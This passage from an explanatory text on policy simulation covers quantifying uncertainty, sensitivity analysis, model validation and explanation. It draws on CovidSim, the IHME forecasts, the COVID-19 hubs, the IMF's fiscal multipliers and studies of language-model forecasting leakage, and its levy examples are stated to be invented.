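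*Chance* makes results differ even when every parameter stays the same. *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* illustrates this with 100 runs of one strategy that differ only in their random seed. Chance is the easiest kind of uncertainty to describe with probabilities, because the program generates it. *Planning as Inference in Epidemiological Models* (2020) says that including chance lets analysts estimate how probable it is that a policy will exceed a limit, such as the number of hospital beds, whereas a model without chance gives them only a yes or no.

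*Structural uncertainty* is doubt about the form of the model, such as whether the levy model should use a linear demand equation (a loss of 240 jobs), a curved one (211) or feedback through crop prices (192). Showing these results side by side is usually more honest than assigning each version a probability and averaging the results, because averaging treats the list of versions as complete when the best model may not be on it.

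*Value judgements* should not have probabilities, because no measurement could show how many farm jobs a clean river is worth. Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020), in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, give the example of the value of a statistical life (roughly the cost of averting one death), which can make a political decision look technical. Analysts can still run the model with several such values and show where the preferred policy changes.

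For policy questions, the uncertainties that nobody can quantify may be larger than the ones in the calculation. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) describes a Dutch estimate that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year. The ministry had asked for a figure that assumed the lines cause leukaemia, so the range left out the most important uncertainty, which was whether they do. A later review found 35 assumptions behind the estimate, and the ones likely to matter most were also the least well supported.

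The NUSAP notation is meant to keep this kind of doubt attached to a number. It records the number, its unit and its spread, along with an expert assessment of reliability and a "pedigree", which scores how people arrived at the number. One pedigree scale runs from direct measurement of a large sample down to crude speculation. In the levy model, an elasticity from ten years of purchase records would score well, but a jobs figure taken from another country would not, even if their ranges were equally narrow.

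### Monte Carlo runs

Monte Carlo simulation turns uncertain inputs into a distribution of results. Analysts choose a distribution for each uncertain input, draw one value from each at random, run the model, record the result, and repeat this thousands of times. The levy's chain is

Y = 20 × e × f × g

where Y is the number of jobs lost, 20 is the percentage rise in price, and e, f and g are the size of the elasticity (0.2 to 0.6), the income effect (0.1 to 0.5) and the jobs effect (40 to 160). Suppose that every value in a range is equally likely (a uniform distribution), and that the inputs are independent, so that a high value of one doesn't make a high value of another more likely.

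The mean is then 240 jobs and the standard deviation is about 150. The distribution is lopsided. Half the runs give fewer than about 204 jobs, and nine in ten give between about 60 and 540. Results near 960 almost never occur.

This model is simple enough to check by hand. The standard deviation of a uniform distribution is its width divided by √12. If c is the square of an input's standard deviation divided by its mean, then c is 0.083 for e, 0.148 for f and 0.120 for g. For a product of independent inputs,

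1 + (standard deviation of Y / mean of Y)² = (1 + 0.083) × (1 + 0.148) × (1 + 0.120) = 1.393

so the standard deviation of Y is 240 × √0.393, or about 150.

More runs make the estimate of the mean more exact but don't reduce this spread. With 100 runs, the standard error of the mean is about 15 jobs, and with 10,000 it is 1.5. If a ministry did 10,000 runs and announced a loss of "240 jobs, plus or minus 3", that margin would reflect only how precisely it had calculated the mean result under its own assumptions.

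The result depends heavily on those assumptions. If values near the middle of each range are more likely than values at the ends (a triangular distribution), the standard deviation falls from 150 to about 103, even though the ranges are the same. The result also depends on treating e and f as independent. Farmers who cut back a little will probably give up their least useful fertiliser first, so they may lose more per 1 per cent when the cut is larger. A high e would then tend to come with a high f. In the extreme case where the two move exactly in step, the mean rises to 267 jobs and the standard deviation to 196. Analysts should therefore try several plausible distributions and report the result as conditional on the ones they chose.

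If the model contains chance events, each run also needs a new random seed. *Simulation of the COVID-19 pandemic on the social network of Slovenia* (2020) both starts each simulation with altered parameters and randomly draws each simulated person's course of illness.

### Finding which input matters

Sobol indices divide the variance of the results (the square of the standard deviation) among the inputs. The first-order index of an input Xᵢ is

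Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result when Xᵢ is fixed and everything else varies. In the levy model, the average result for a given elasticity is 600 × e, which runs from 120 to 360 jobs. The variance of those averages is 4,800 and the total variance is about 22,640, so the elasticity's first-order index is 0.21.

The total index also includes the variance that an input causes in combination with others:

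Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

| Input (invented) | First-order index | Total index | Jobs lost when only this input varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | 0.21 | 0.27 | 120 to 360 |
| Income effect | 0.38 | 0.46 | 80 to 400 |
| Jobs effect | 0.31 | 0.38 | 96 to 384 |

The first-order indices add up to about 0.89. Interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another, account for the remaining 11 per cent. For example, with the jobs effect at 100, raising the income effect from its lowest to its highest value reduces the number of jobs by 160 if the elasticity is 0.2 but by 480 if it is 0.6. The total indices add up to more than 1 because each interaction counts towards every input involved in it.

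The ministry can use the first-order indices to plan its research. If it learned the income effect exactly, the variance would fall by 38 per cent on average, equivalent to cutting the standard deviation from 150 to about 119. The total indices are more useful for deciding what to ignore, because an input with a total index close to zero can stay at its central value with little harm. Both kinds of index depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The size of the levy has an index of zero here only because the analysts fixed it at 20 per cent.

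One very uncertain input can make the rest of a model's detail almost irrelevant. Saltelli and colleagues' 2020 article gives the example of a US model of the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain. The model had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters, but the time water would take to seep down to the waste was uncertain by a factor of about 1,000.

Calculating the indices can take a lot of computing. A common method requires N × (k + 2) runs for k inputs, where N is often 1,000 or more. With N at 1,000, that is 5,000 runs for the levy's three inputs and 22,000 for a model with 20 inputs. If a single run takes hours, analysts need an emulator.

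### Why changing one input at a time misleads

A very common approach that takes less computation is to change one input at a time while keeping the others at their central values. For the levy, varying the income effect produces the widest range, 80 to 400 jobs. When all three inputs vary together, the range is 16 to 960. Almost a quarter of the Monte Carlo runs fall outside 80 to 400, about 10 per cent below and 15 per cent above, so the narrower range leaves out more than a few extreme results.

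The method fails because it never tries two unusual values together. Saltelli and colleagues borrow a comparison with a scaffold of several connected stairs, which can't be tested for safety by shaking one stair at a time. They also cite US Environmental Protection Agency guidance that an analysis should evaluate each input while varying all the others, and should cover interactions between inputs.

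Three researchers who co-wrote the 2020 article re-examined forecasts of how much land farmers will irrigate. They simultaneously varied population growth, the spread of irrigation and the equation linking them, and the estimates differed more than fivefold. Analysts can vary a structural choice, such as which equation to use, along with the parameters by treating it as one more input.

Modellers still use one-at-a-time analysis. *The impact of human behavioral adaptation stratified by immune status*, a model of Covid-19 in South Korea, ranks its 15 most influential parameters this way, and assumes a range of plus or minus 25 per cent where reliable data are lacking. An arbitrary range like this affects the ranking, because a parameter looks more influential when its range is wider.

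*Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* describes the modelling Cornell University used when deciding whether to reopen its campus in 2020. It shows the effect of changing one influential parameter alone, then evaluates 2,000 combinations of all the parameters, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling. Changing one input is a good way to check that the model responds in the right direction, but the range it gives should not be presented to ministers as the uncertainty of the result.

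### Comparing several models

Varying a model's parameters cannot reveal an effect that its equations leave out. The usual way to look for structural errors like this is to give several models the same question. During the pandemic, the UK government's modelling advisory group, SPI-M-O, typically combined 8 to 12 models for projections a few weeks ahead. Ferguson says that such combinations have proved more reliable in the short term than any single model. For longer-term policy scenarios, SPI-M-O compared results less formally. It requested comparable work from at least two academic groups, and nearly always from three or more.

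Disagreement is often the most useful outcome, because analysts can trace it to an assumption. Ferguson told a UK parliamentary committee that differences between groups came mostly from how they interpreted the data, and less from the models themselves. He gave the example of reopening schools, when it was unclear how easily children caught and passed on the virus. Averaging can hide this information. Sherratt (2024), who studied collaborative modelling in the UK and Europe, found that combining estimates of the reproduction number (how many people each infected person infects) may make outbreaks harder to detect.

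Agreement between models is weaker evidence if the models are related. They may share code, data or parameter values, or their builders may have learned the same methods. Imperial College's two main UK models, CovidSim and SirCovid, used the same component for the severity of the disease, so a match between their death tolls could not test whether that component was right. Ferguson says that none of the SPI-M-O models in use up to 23 March 2020 explicitly represented care homes or the spread of infection within hospitals, largely because data and time were short. Agreement among those models could not have revealed that omission.

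The formula used to show that 20 correlated regions counted as far fewer independent ones in the dispute over climate damage also applies to models. If the errors of ten models have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only as reliable as the average of 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent models. Analysts rarely know the correlation, but they can list what the models have in common. The similar results from the three versions of the levy model are less reassuring because all three use the same central values for the elasticity, the income effect and the jobs effect.

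### CovidSim and Report 9

The best-known dispute about uncertainty in a policy simulation concerns CovidSim, an agent-based model from Imperial College London that used no AI. It divides a country into cells of one square kilometre, fills them with simulated people, and assigns each person to a household and, where relevant, a school or workplace. It can therefore directly represent measures such as school closures and household quarantine. A simpler "compartmental" model, which only counts how many people are susceptible, infected or recovered, can represent most such measures only as a general fall in contacts.

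Ferguson's group published its results in Report 9 on 16 March 2020. Report 9 compared mitigation, which slows an epidemic, with suppression, which aims to make it shrink. It estimated that 510,000 people would die in Britain if no action were taken, and concluded that "epidemic suppression is the only viable strategy at the current time".

Nature's *What COVID forecasters can learn from climate models* (2020) says the simulation helped to convince British and US politicians to introduce lockdowns. Ferguson gives the report a smaller role, writing that the British decision had in essence been made the day before it was published. The model could still have influenced that decision, because his group had been giving CovidSim results to the government's scientific advisers for weeks. On 14 March he had also sent officials slides comparing the two strategies, which he believes ministers saw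 the next morning.

The figure of 510,000 deaths hardly depended on CovidSim's detail. Ferguson points out that any standard epidemic model would predict at least 80 per cent of the population catching a new virus this infectious if nobody did anything to stop it. That means about 500,000 deaths in the UK if 0.9 to 1 per cent of infected people die, but about 50,000 if only 0.1 per cent do. The fatality rate was therefore critical, and simulating households and workplaces could not establish it.

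Saltelli and colleagues used the figure of 510,000 as an example of spurious precision. Readers might take it to be accurate to two digits, but when the modellers varied just one parameter, their estimates ranged from 410,000 to 550,000. By the standards of the levy example, even that range was probably too narrow. This uncertainty would not have changed the main conclusion, though. Ferguson says hospital demand would have been several times normal capacity even with a fatality rate of about 0.4 per cent, the bottom of his group's estimated range.

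### Releasing and reproducing the code

Imperial had adapted CovidSim from a pandemic influenza planning model, and outsiders could not inspect its code when Report 9 came out. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) quotes Ferguson as saying that the code was not a mess but "all in my head, completely undocumented". The paper argues that reusing a model for a new purpose requires evidence that the model suits that purpose and that its old parameters are still valid.

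In April 2020 Imperial released a reorganised version of the code, prepared with help from Microsoft and GitHub. The parameter files and scripts needed to reproduce Report 9 followed shortly afterwards. Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge then ran the new version and reproduced the report's key findings. On 29 May he issued a certificate through CODECHECK (2020), a scheme for checking published computations.

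This check was useful but narrow. Eglen did not review the epidemiology, and *CODECHECK Certificate 2020-011* (Eglen, 2020), which concerns another Imperial paper, notes that such a check does not establish whether the analysis is correct. Reproducing a result shows that the published code and inputs produce the published numbers, but the reproduction will repeat any error in those inputs.

### Six thousand runs

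The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, commissioned a study of how much CovidSim's results depended on its inputs. Peter Coveney of University College London led the team, which included Wouter Edeling in Amsterdam. They counted 940 parameters in the code, many of which had no role in simulating Covid-19. With advice from Imperial, they narrowed the list to 60 for exploratory tests, and then to the 19 that most affected the results.

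They gave each of the 19 inputs a uniform range based on data or expert opinion. A regular grid was impractical with so many inputs, so they used an adaptive method that starts with very few values of each input and adds more only for those that change the result. They ran CovidSim 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios on a supercomputer in Poland.

In one scenario, the government imposed strict measures whenever weekly intensive-care admissions reached 60. Report 9 had estimated 8,700 deaths for this scenario. The new runs averaged about 15,000, and some produced more than 40,000. Up to two-thirds of the variation came from three inputs: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before infected people isolated themselves. The last two depend on how people behave and how well policies work, which could not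 have been measured in a laboratory.

In this scenario, the spread of the results relative to their mean was about three times the average relative spread of the inputs. In the other scenario, it was about twice. Even the levy's chain of three multiplications has a ratio of 1.8 by this measure. A high ratio is a reason to report a range, but it doesn't prove that a model is badly built.

Coveney told Nature that Imperial's results overestimated how far a lockdown would reduce deaths, because the researchers had not appreciated how sensitive CovidSim was to its inputs. Part of the gap probably arises because epidemics grow exponentially. Suppose an outbreak starts with one case, and cases are equally likely to double every three days or every five. After 30 days there would be 1,024 cases or 64, an average of 544. A single run with the average growth rate would give only 256. Running such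 a model with the best estimate of every input can therefore give a result well below the average of the plausible results. The size of the gap also depends on the ranges that Coveney's team chose for the inputs.

Even with parameter uncertainty included, CovidSim's simulated epidemic took off too slowly in both scenarios, and its ranges did not capture the recorded deaths well. The real lockdown began later than the scenarios assumed, so this was not a fair test of a forecast. But the comparison shows that Imperial could have published the full range from 3,000 runs and still been too confident, because the scenario's assumptions and the model's structure were uncertain too.

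### The modellers' reply

Ferguson agreed with most of Coveney's points about the benefits of probabilistic results, but told Nature that "we just weren't in a position to do that in March". He said his group had since added ways to represent uncertainty in CovidSim's inputs. For England's second lockdown, in November 2020, the government used a simpler Imperial model, which the group could run several times a week and fit to new data.

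The climate physicist Tim Palmer disagreed about the remedy, arguing that only large ensembles on the most powerful computers would give the most reliable projections. In an emergency, Ferguson's choice seems better, because a team learns more about its uncertainty by running a simple model thousands of times than by running a detailed one only a few times. The exception is a question that depends on the detail, such as whether to quarantine whole households.

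Ferguson's other reply concerns the purpose of Report 9, which he describes in his statement to the inquiry as "primarily pedagogical". The report was meant to show how mitigation differs from suppression, and that any strategy that failed to make the epidemic shrink would overwhelm hospitals. It explored scenarios and did not make a forecast. He adds that the group could equally have used a simpler model, and that its own later compartmental model and one from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine gave very similar results.

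This is a good defence of the report's main conclusion. Even 40,000 deaths under suppression is a small fraction of the 510,000 projected for doing nothing, so the wider range would not have reversed the comparison. The defence is weaker for individual figures like 8,700, which could have misled anyone choosing between two versions of suppression or planning hospital capacity. The similar results from other models also carry less weight because none of those models included care homes at the time. CovidSim was not the government's only source, however. Rowland Kao, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told Nature that it would be too simple to think that the decision rested on one model.

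Epidemic models also could not calculate whether a policy was "viable". Ferguson (2023), in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, explains that the word meant a policy that met the government's by then explicit goal of not overwhelming the health service. He also says that nobody formally weighed the harm of over-reacting against the harm of under-reacting. CovidSim could not have done so because it did not model the economy. Imperial's team later applied another model, Daedalus, which divides the economy into 63 sectors and can search for restrictions that preserve the most output while keeping hospital demand below a limit that someone still has to choose.

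## Testing the model against events

In nine out of ten Monte Carlo runs, the levy model gave a loss of between 60 and 540 jobs. Judging whether the real loss would fall in that range requires validation, which means checking whether a model is good enough for its intended use. The most direct way to do this is to compare the model's results with what happened.

### Fitting, withholding and forecasting

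The weakest comparison uses the same data that went into building the model. If the ministry has 20 years of fertiliser sales, analysts can choose the parameters that bring the model's sales closest to the real ones. A model that still fits poorly has a serious problem, but a good fit is easy to get, because a curve with 20 adjustable parameters can go exactly through 20 points, whatever caused them.

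Out-of-sample testing uses data that played no part in setting the parameters. The analysts might fit the model to the first 15 years and predict the last five, or fit it to every district but one and predict the missing district. This is a stronger test because parameters that only matched accidents of the first 15 years will not help with the next five. The test is weaker if the analysts withhold years at random, because the model can do well by interpolating between the years on either side, which is much easier than predicting next year. It is also weaker if a withheld district shares its weather and prices with the districts next door.

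The analysts still know what happened in the last five years, which weakens the test. They may include a drought variable because they remember the drought, or try ten versions of the model and keep the one that passes, which makes the withheld years part of the fitting. Publishing a forecast before the event prevents both problems, so it is a stronger test. The forecast needs a date, a precisely defined quantity and a range. The drawback is the wait, which could be many years for a policy's effect on rivers.

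### Interval coverage

Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the ranges stated for them. If a model gives 100 ranges at the 95 per cent level, about 95 should contain the outcome. If only 60 do, the ranges are too narrow, and the shortfall directly measures false precision.

Measuring coverage takes many outcomes. If a model's 95 per cent ranges are perfectly calibrated, 20 independent outcomes will all fall inside them only 36 per cent of the time, so one or two misses do not show that the ranges are too narrow. Outcomes that move together, such as deaths in neighbouring states on the same day, provide less evidence than independent ones, as do the correlated regions in the dispute over climate damage.

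Coverage also needs a companion measure, because a forecaster can achieve it by giving uselessly wide ranges. The interval score penalises both width and misses:

score = width of the range + (2 / α) × distance from the range to the outcome

The distance is zero if the outcome is inside the range, α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside it (0.05 for a 95 per cent range), and lower scores are better. Suppose one team gives a 95 per cent range of 850 to 950 thousand tonnes for next year's fertiliser sales, and another gives 890 to 910. If sales are 900, the first team scores 100 and the second scores 20. At 912, both score 100, because each thousand tonnes outside the range adds 40 to the score. At 930, the first team still scores 100 and the second scores 820.

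### The IHME death forecasts

In March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, began forecasting Covid-19 deaths and the need for hospital beds and ventilators in each US state. Its work came up at White House press conferences. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared IHME's daily forecasts with the deaths that Johns Hopkins University recorded. It treated the model as a black box, which is possible because measuring coverage requires only the stated ranges and the outcomes.

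The table shows forecasts made one day ahead with a stated range of 95 per cent.

| Day forecast (2020) | Locations inside the range | Deaths below the range | Deaths above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| 31 March | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| 1 April | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| 2 April | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| 4 April | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| 13 April | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| 17 April | 100% | 0% | 0% |
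| 29 April | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| 2 May | 45% | 47% | 8% |

More recent data did not help the initial model much. For 1 April, the ranges published three days ahead contained the outcome in 43 per cent of locations, those published two days ahead in 37 per cent, and those published the day before in 24 per cent.

IHME updated the model several times in April, and coverage improved. But Marchant and colleagues found that the ranges had become much wider relative to the predicted deaths, while the central predictions had not become more accurate. From 17 April the model mostly predicted too few deaths. A major revision in early May narrowed the ranges again, and coverage fell to 45 per cent. Most of the errors were now overestimates. For 4 May, 71 per cent of locations had fewer deaths than the bottom of their range.

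Some of the early misses probably reflect irregular reporting. Deaths were below the range in 47 per cent of locations on 30 March and above it in 51 per cent the next day, and an epidemic doesn't change direction that quickly. But IHME gave ranges for daily deaths, so it should have allowed for irregular reporting, even if hospitals plan for weeks rather than for the next day's count.

Better coverage was possible at the time, at least for an easier task. *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020) reports that its ranges for US counties had mean coverage of 95 per cent from 11 April to 10 May and 97 per cent over the following six weeks. The task was easier because many of those counties had few or no deaths. According to *Modeling and forecasting the COVID‐19 pandemic time‐series data*, most models struggled to provide reliable ranges between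 August and December 2020.

### Collections of models

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a University of Massachusetts laboratory set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020 to collect forecasts before the outcomes were known and combine them. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) assessed 28 models that predicted weekly deaths in 55 locations over 79 weeks. Accuracy varied greatly between models and over time within the same model. The combined forecast, or ensemble, performed better than every model that contributed to it. With an ensemble, officials also don't have to guess which model will do best next month.

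The Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, is closer to policy simulation. It asked four to nine teams at a time to project the next 3 to 12 months under four scenarios. These usually combined two levels of one uncertain factor or policy, such as vaccine uptake, with two levels of another, such as how easily a new variant spread.

To combine models that disagreed, the hub averaged their probabilities after excluding the highest and lowest values. Suppose one model predicts 90 to 110 deaths and another 190 to 210. Averaging the probabilities keeps both possibilities in the combined forecast, while averaging the ends of the ranges gives 140 to 160, which neither team believes.

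*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between projections that miss because the scenario's assumptions did not come true and those that miss because the model was wrong even though the assumptions held. Unexpected variants overturned the assumptions in 7 of the 14 published rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection. To judge the models, the researchers therefore selected the scenarios and weeks in which the assumptions were closest to reality, 31 per cent of the total.

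For weekly deaths, the ensemble's 95 per cent ranges contained 78 per cent of outcomes, compared with a median of 42 per cent for individual models. The paper's abstract describes the ensemble's coverage as "near target levels", which seems generous, because about one outcome in five fell outside ranges that should have missed one in twenty. On a measure built from interval scores, where lower is better, the ensemble's average score was 58 per cent lower than that of a simple assumption that deaths would stay at their current level. But when cases, hospital admissions or deaths were rising, its central projection showed a rise only 24 per cent of the time.

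Howerton and colleagues also note that they did not test the difference between scenarios with and without a policy, which is what a policy simulation is meant to estimate. Public health officials used that difference when deciding to recommend updated boosters for a wide age range in September 2022.

### Why an untried policy is hard to test

A prediction can match events and still be wrong about a policy's effect, because nobody can observe the outcome both with and without the policy. Suppose the levy model predicts that a river will have 40 milligrams of nitrate per litre with the levy and 50 without it. Ministers introduce the levy, and the river has 40. If a dry year would have brought nitrate down to 42 anyway, the levy reduced it by 2, not by the 10 that the model predicted.

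People change their behaviour in response to a policy. Farmers who have always ignored small price changes might react strongly to a permanent tax, or organise to have it repealed. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Years of accurate forecasts under the old policy are therefore limited evidence that a model will be accurate under the new one.

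A warning can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. Cramer and colleagues list this feedback among the difficulties of forecasting epidemics. Nobody could test CovidSim's estimate that 510,000 people in Britain would die if no action were taken, because the government did act. But modellers can't assume that every failed warning was wrong because people heeded it. They need separate evidence that people responded and that the response was large enough to explain the gap between the forecast and the outcome.

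### Finding a substitute for the missing outcome

A randomised trial comes closest to observing both outcomes. The ministry could draw lots to decide which 50 of 100 districts pay the levy first, then compare the difference between the two groups with the model's prediction. Any differences between the groups at the start would be due to chance. However, farmers might buy fertiliser in a nearby district without the levy, and a levy in half the country would affect crop prices less than a national one.

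In a natural experiment, circumstances divide people into groups instead of the researchers. If a neighbouring country taxed fertiliser and this one did not, analysts could compare farms on the two sides of the border:

effect = (change on the taxed side) − (change on the untaxed side)

If use fell from 100 to 90 kilograms per hectare on the taxed side and from 100 to 96 on the other, the estimated effect of the tax would be a fall of 6 kilograms per hectare. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the tax, use would have changed by the same amount on both sides. A drought would bias the estimate only if it affected the two sides differently.

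Analysts can also run the model on past policies, giving it only the information available before each one began. This test works best with policies they did not use to estimate the model's parameters.

Finally, they can check intermediate quantities. They may never be able to separate the levy's effect on jobs from everything else that affects rural employment, but fertiliser sales figures will be available within a year. If the model predicted an 8 per cent fall and sales fell by 3 per cent, with no other obvious cause, the jobs estimate needs revising, whatever happens to total employment. Checking each link also exposes errors that cancel each other out, such as an elasticity that is too high and an income effect that is too low.

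### The IMF's fiscal multipliers

One of the best-known tests of a policy assumption compared many countries that adopted the same policy to different degrees. During the financial crisis, many European governments planned large cuts, and economists, forecasting without AI, disagreed about how much these would slow growth. The fiscal multiplier measures this effect as the change in economic output for each unit of government spending cuts or tax rises. With a multiplier of 0.5, a cut worth 1 per cent of GDP reduces output by 0.5 per cent.

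Olivier Blanchard was then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose forecasts the study examined. Blanchard and Leigh (2013), in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, took the IMF's April 2010 forecasts for 26 European economies and fitted the equation

growth forecast error = α + β × planned cuts + unexplained remainder

The forecast error is actual growth in 2010 and 2011 minus forecast growth, and planned cuts are the forecast reduction in the government's underlying deficit as a percentage of GDP. If the forecasters had judged the effect of cuts correctly, the coefficient β should be zero, because countries with large cuts would do no worse against their forecasts than countries with small ones. The estimate was −1.095, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.6 to −1.6. For each additional 1 per cent of GDP in planned cuts, output was about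 1 per cent lower than forecast.

This means that the multiplier was about 1 higher than the forecasts implied, not that it was 1. Forecasters did not use an explicit multiplier, so its actual size is partly a guess, but Blanchard and Leigh concluded that it was well above 1 in the early years of the crisis. They suggested that central banks could not offset the cuts because interest rates were close to zero, and that households short of credit had to spend less when their income fell.

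Critics objected that a few countries drove the result. Without Germany and Greece, which had the largest policy changes, β weakens to −0.776 but remains statistically significant. For all advanced economies, it is −0.538 and not significant. Blanchard and Leigh attribute this weaker result mainly to outliers such as New Zealand, where an earthquake followed the forecast. A method that gives outliers less weight produces an estimate of −0.955 for all advanced economies.

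According to VoxEU, an economic policy website, OECD research from 2014 and 2015 also suggested that the result depends on Greece. The OECD offered another explanation, that forecasters had expected the euro crisis to fade and governments' borrowing costs to fall. Blanchard and Leigh had already argued that later borrowing costs are a poor control, because cuts that slow growth can make lenders nervous. When they controlled for how risky lenders considered each government's debt in early 2010, the estimate hardly changed. That answers much of the objection, though 26 countries in a single crisis are too few to separate the causes cleanly.

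The Dutch government's economic policy bureau, CPB, repeated the analysis with data up to October 2015.

| Period | Blanchard and Leigh | CPB |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | −0.699* | −0.674* |
| 2010–11 | −1.095* | −1.311* |
| 2011–12 | −0.467 | −0.477 |
| 2012–13 | −0.358* | −0.502 |
| 2013–14 | | 0.092 |
| 2014–15 | | 0.037 |

\* Statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

The finding for the early crisis therefore held when the data were revised, but it did not extend to later years, perhaps because forecasters had learned from their mistakes or multipliers had fallen. Neither study shows that governments should have avoided cuts altogether, since short-term growth is only one consideration.

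In pre-crisis forecasts, for 1997 to 2008, β was −0.077, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is worrying for anyone testing a policy model, because the IMF's treatment of fiscal policy would have passed more than a decade of tests against events, and then failed when interest rates approached zero and governments most needed the estimate.

### When the AI already knows the outcome

Another problem with testing a language model on past policies is leakage, which occurs when information about the outcome reaches the model before it makes its prediction. For example, a model that has read about the results of a tax reform can appear to predict them. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) distinguishes leakage through web searches from leakage through training.

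Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not fully prevent that knowledge from improving its forecasts. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. They scored each answer by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The models did better on questions whose answers had appeared before their training ended than on later ones, and the instruction closed only 48 per cent of that gap.

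The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data included that period, did better than GPT-5.1, whose data ended before it (0.136 against 0.204). On questions whose answers neither model could have known, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem, because models trained to reason at length almost never mentioned later events, yet had larger gaps than the others.

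Restricting searches by date is also unreliable. *TEMPO* (2026) found that a strict date filter let through articles containing later information, including actual contract details when the task was to predict salaries.

Researchers can check whether an AI system has memorised an answer by changing the correct one. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) did this with LaLonde's data, a standard test case for methods of estimating effects, in which the known answer is $1,794. The researchers disguised the data and shifted the true effect by various amounts. If the AI system had been reciting the known answer, its estimates would have stayed near $1,794. Instead, they moved by about 80 cents for each dollar of the shift. This shows that the system was analysing the data, though not that its estimates were accurate.

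The cleanest way to test a model is to use results that appeared after its training ended. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78 per cent accuracy on 276 experiments, but the experiments came from well-known economics literature that might have been in the model's training data.

### Tests on later outcomes

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the plans that researchers had registered before running their studies, and asked the models to predict the effects. To reduce the chance that the models had already seen the results, the test used only results first made public in 2026, after each model's training data ended, and the models could not search the web. Vivalt also excluded papers whose findings had appeared earlier in talks, abstracts or the press. The final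 sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, answered 862 questions from 21 papers released since May. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome being studied. Many of the real effects were also small, so comparing Astra with simple rules is more informative. Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

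The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, 80 per cent ranges contained between 74.7 and 82.9 per cent of the results. For the oldest, GPT-5.1, the figure was 65.3 per cent. Errors tended to be larger where the ranges were wider, which could help a ministry decide where a trial is most worthwhile.

Vivalt concludes that such forecasts could inform policy where no trial exists. That is reasonable for a narrow question that resembles the studies tested, nearly all of which were randomised trials. One question, for example, concerned the share of a shop's visitors who would buy something. A national levy that changes crop prices is a different kind of problem. The sample also favours studies with detailed plans and results that closely matched the questions, and such studies may be easier to predict. The language models predicted each effect directly,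 without a simulation, so the results are not evidence that populations of LLM agents would be equally accurate.

*GPS-Bench* tests something closer to a simulation of policymaking. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) collected 1,233 laws, bills and other policy documents on AI, and asked language models which measures would pass, whom they would affect, and whether each group would gain or lose. The main model's training data ended in September 2021, and the test cases date from 2024 onwards.

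The score for predicting passage was the average of the success rates on measures that passed and measures that failed. The language model scored 0.80 from the text of the bill and 0.89 when it also had a record of preceding events. A rule that used only the measure's jurisdiction scored 0.86, so most of the apparent skill required no understanding of the policy.

Simulating each affected group as a separate agent produced worse predictions of who would gain or lose. A single language model that considered all the groups together scored 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Separate agents scored 0.65, or 0.70 after three rounds of messages between them. The correct answers were human judgements based on published evidence, and they covered only the direction of an effect, so a model could score well and still be wrong about the size of an effect by a factor of ten.

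Le and colleagues also wanted to test predictions of passage with full protection against leakage, but found only three failed measures recent enough to use. Unlike passage, which is known at once, a bill's failure may not be certain until the legislature adjourns. They have therefore kept 68 dated predictions to score after the current US Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

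## Explaining a simulated result

A minister may have no idea why a model predicts a loss of 240 jobs, even if the model's results match past events well. If a farming union disputes that figure, the ministry needs to be able to say what it assumed, which assumptions matter most, and what would change its advice. These are separate questions, and a method that helps answer one may be useless for another.

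### What people need explained

| Question | Who might ask | Method | Answer for the levy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which assumptions did the modellers make? | A farming union | Model documentation | Farmers respond to price in a straight line, and every 1% of lost farm income costs 100 jobs |
| What drove the result? | A Treasury analyst | Attribution | New evidence on elasticity adds 156 jobs to the loss |
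| Through which mechanism? | An adviser on rural policy | Switching links off | Higher crop prices save 48 jobs |
| What would reverse the recommendation? | The minister | Counterfactual runs | Three moderately worse inputs together |
| Where did each number come from? | An outside reviewer | Data provenance | The income effect comes from field trials |

Much of the software sold as "explainable AI" answers only the second question, usually with a chart that ranks the inputs by importance. A minister deciding on the levy would probably find an answer to the fourth question more useful.

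### Documenting the model

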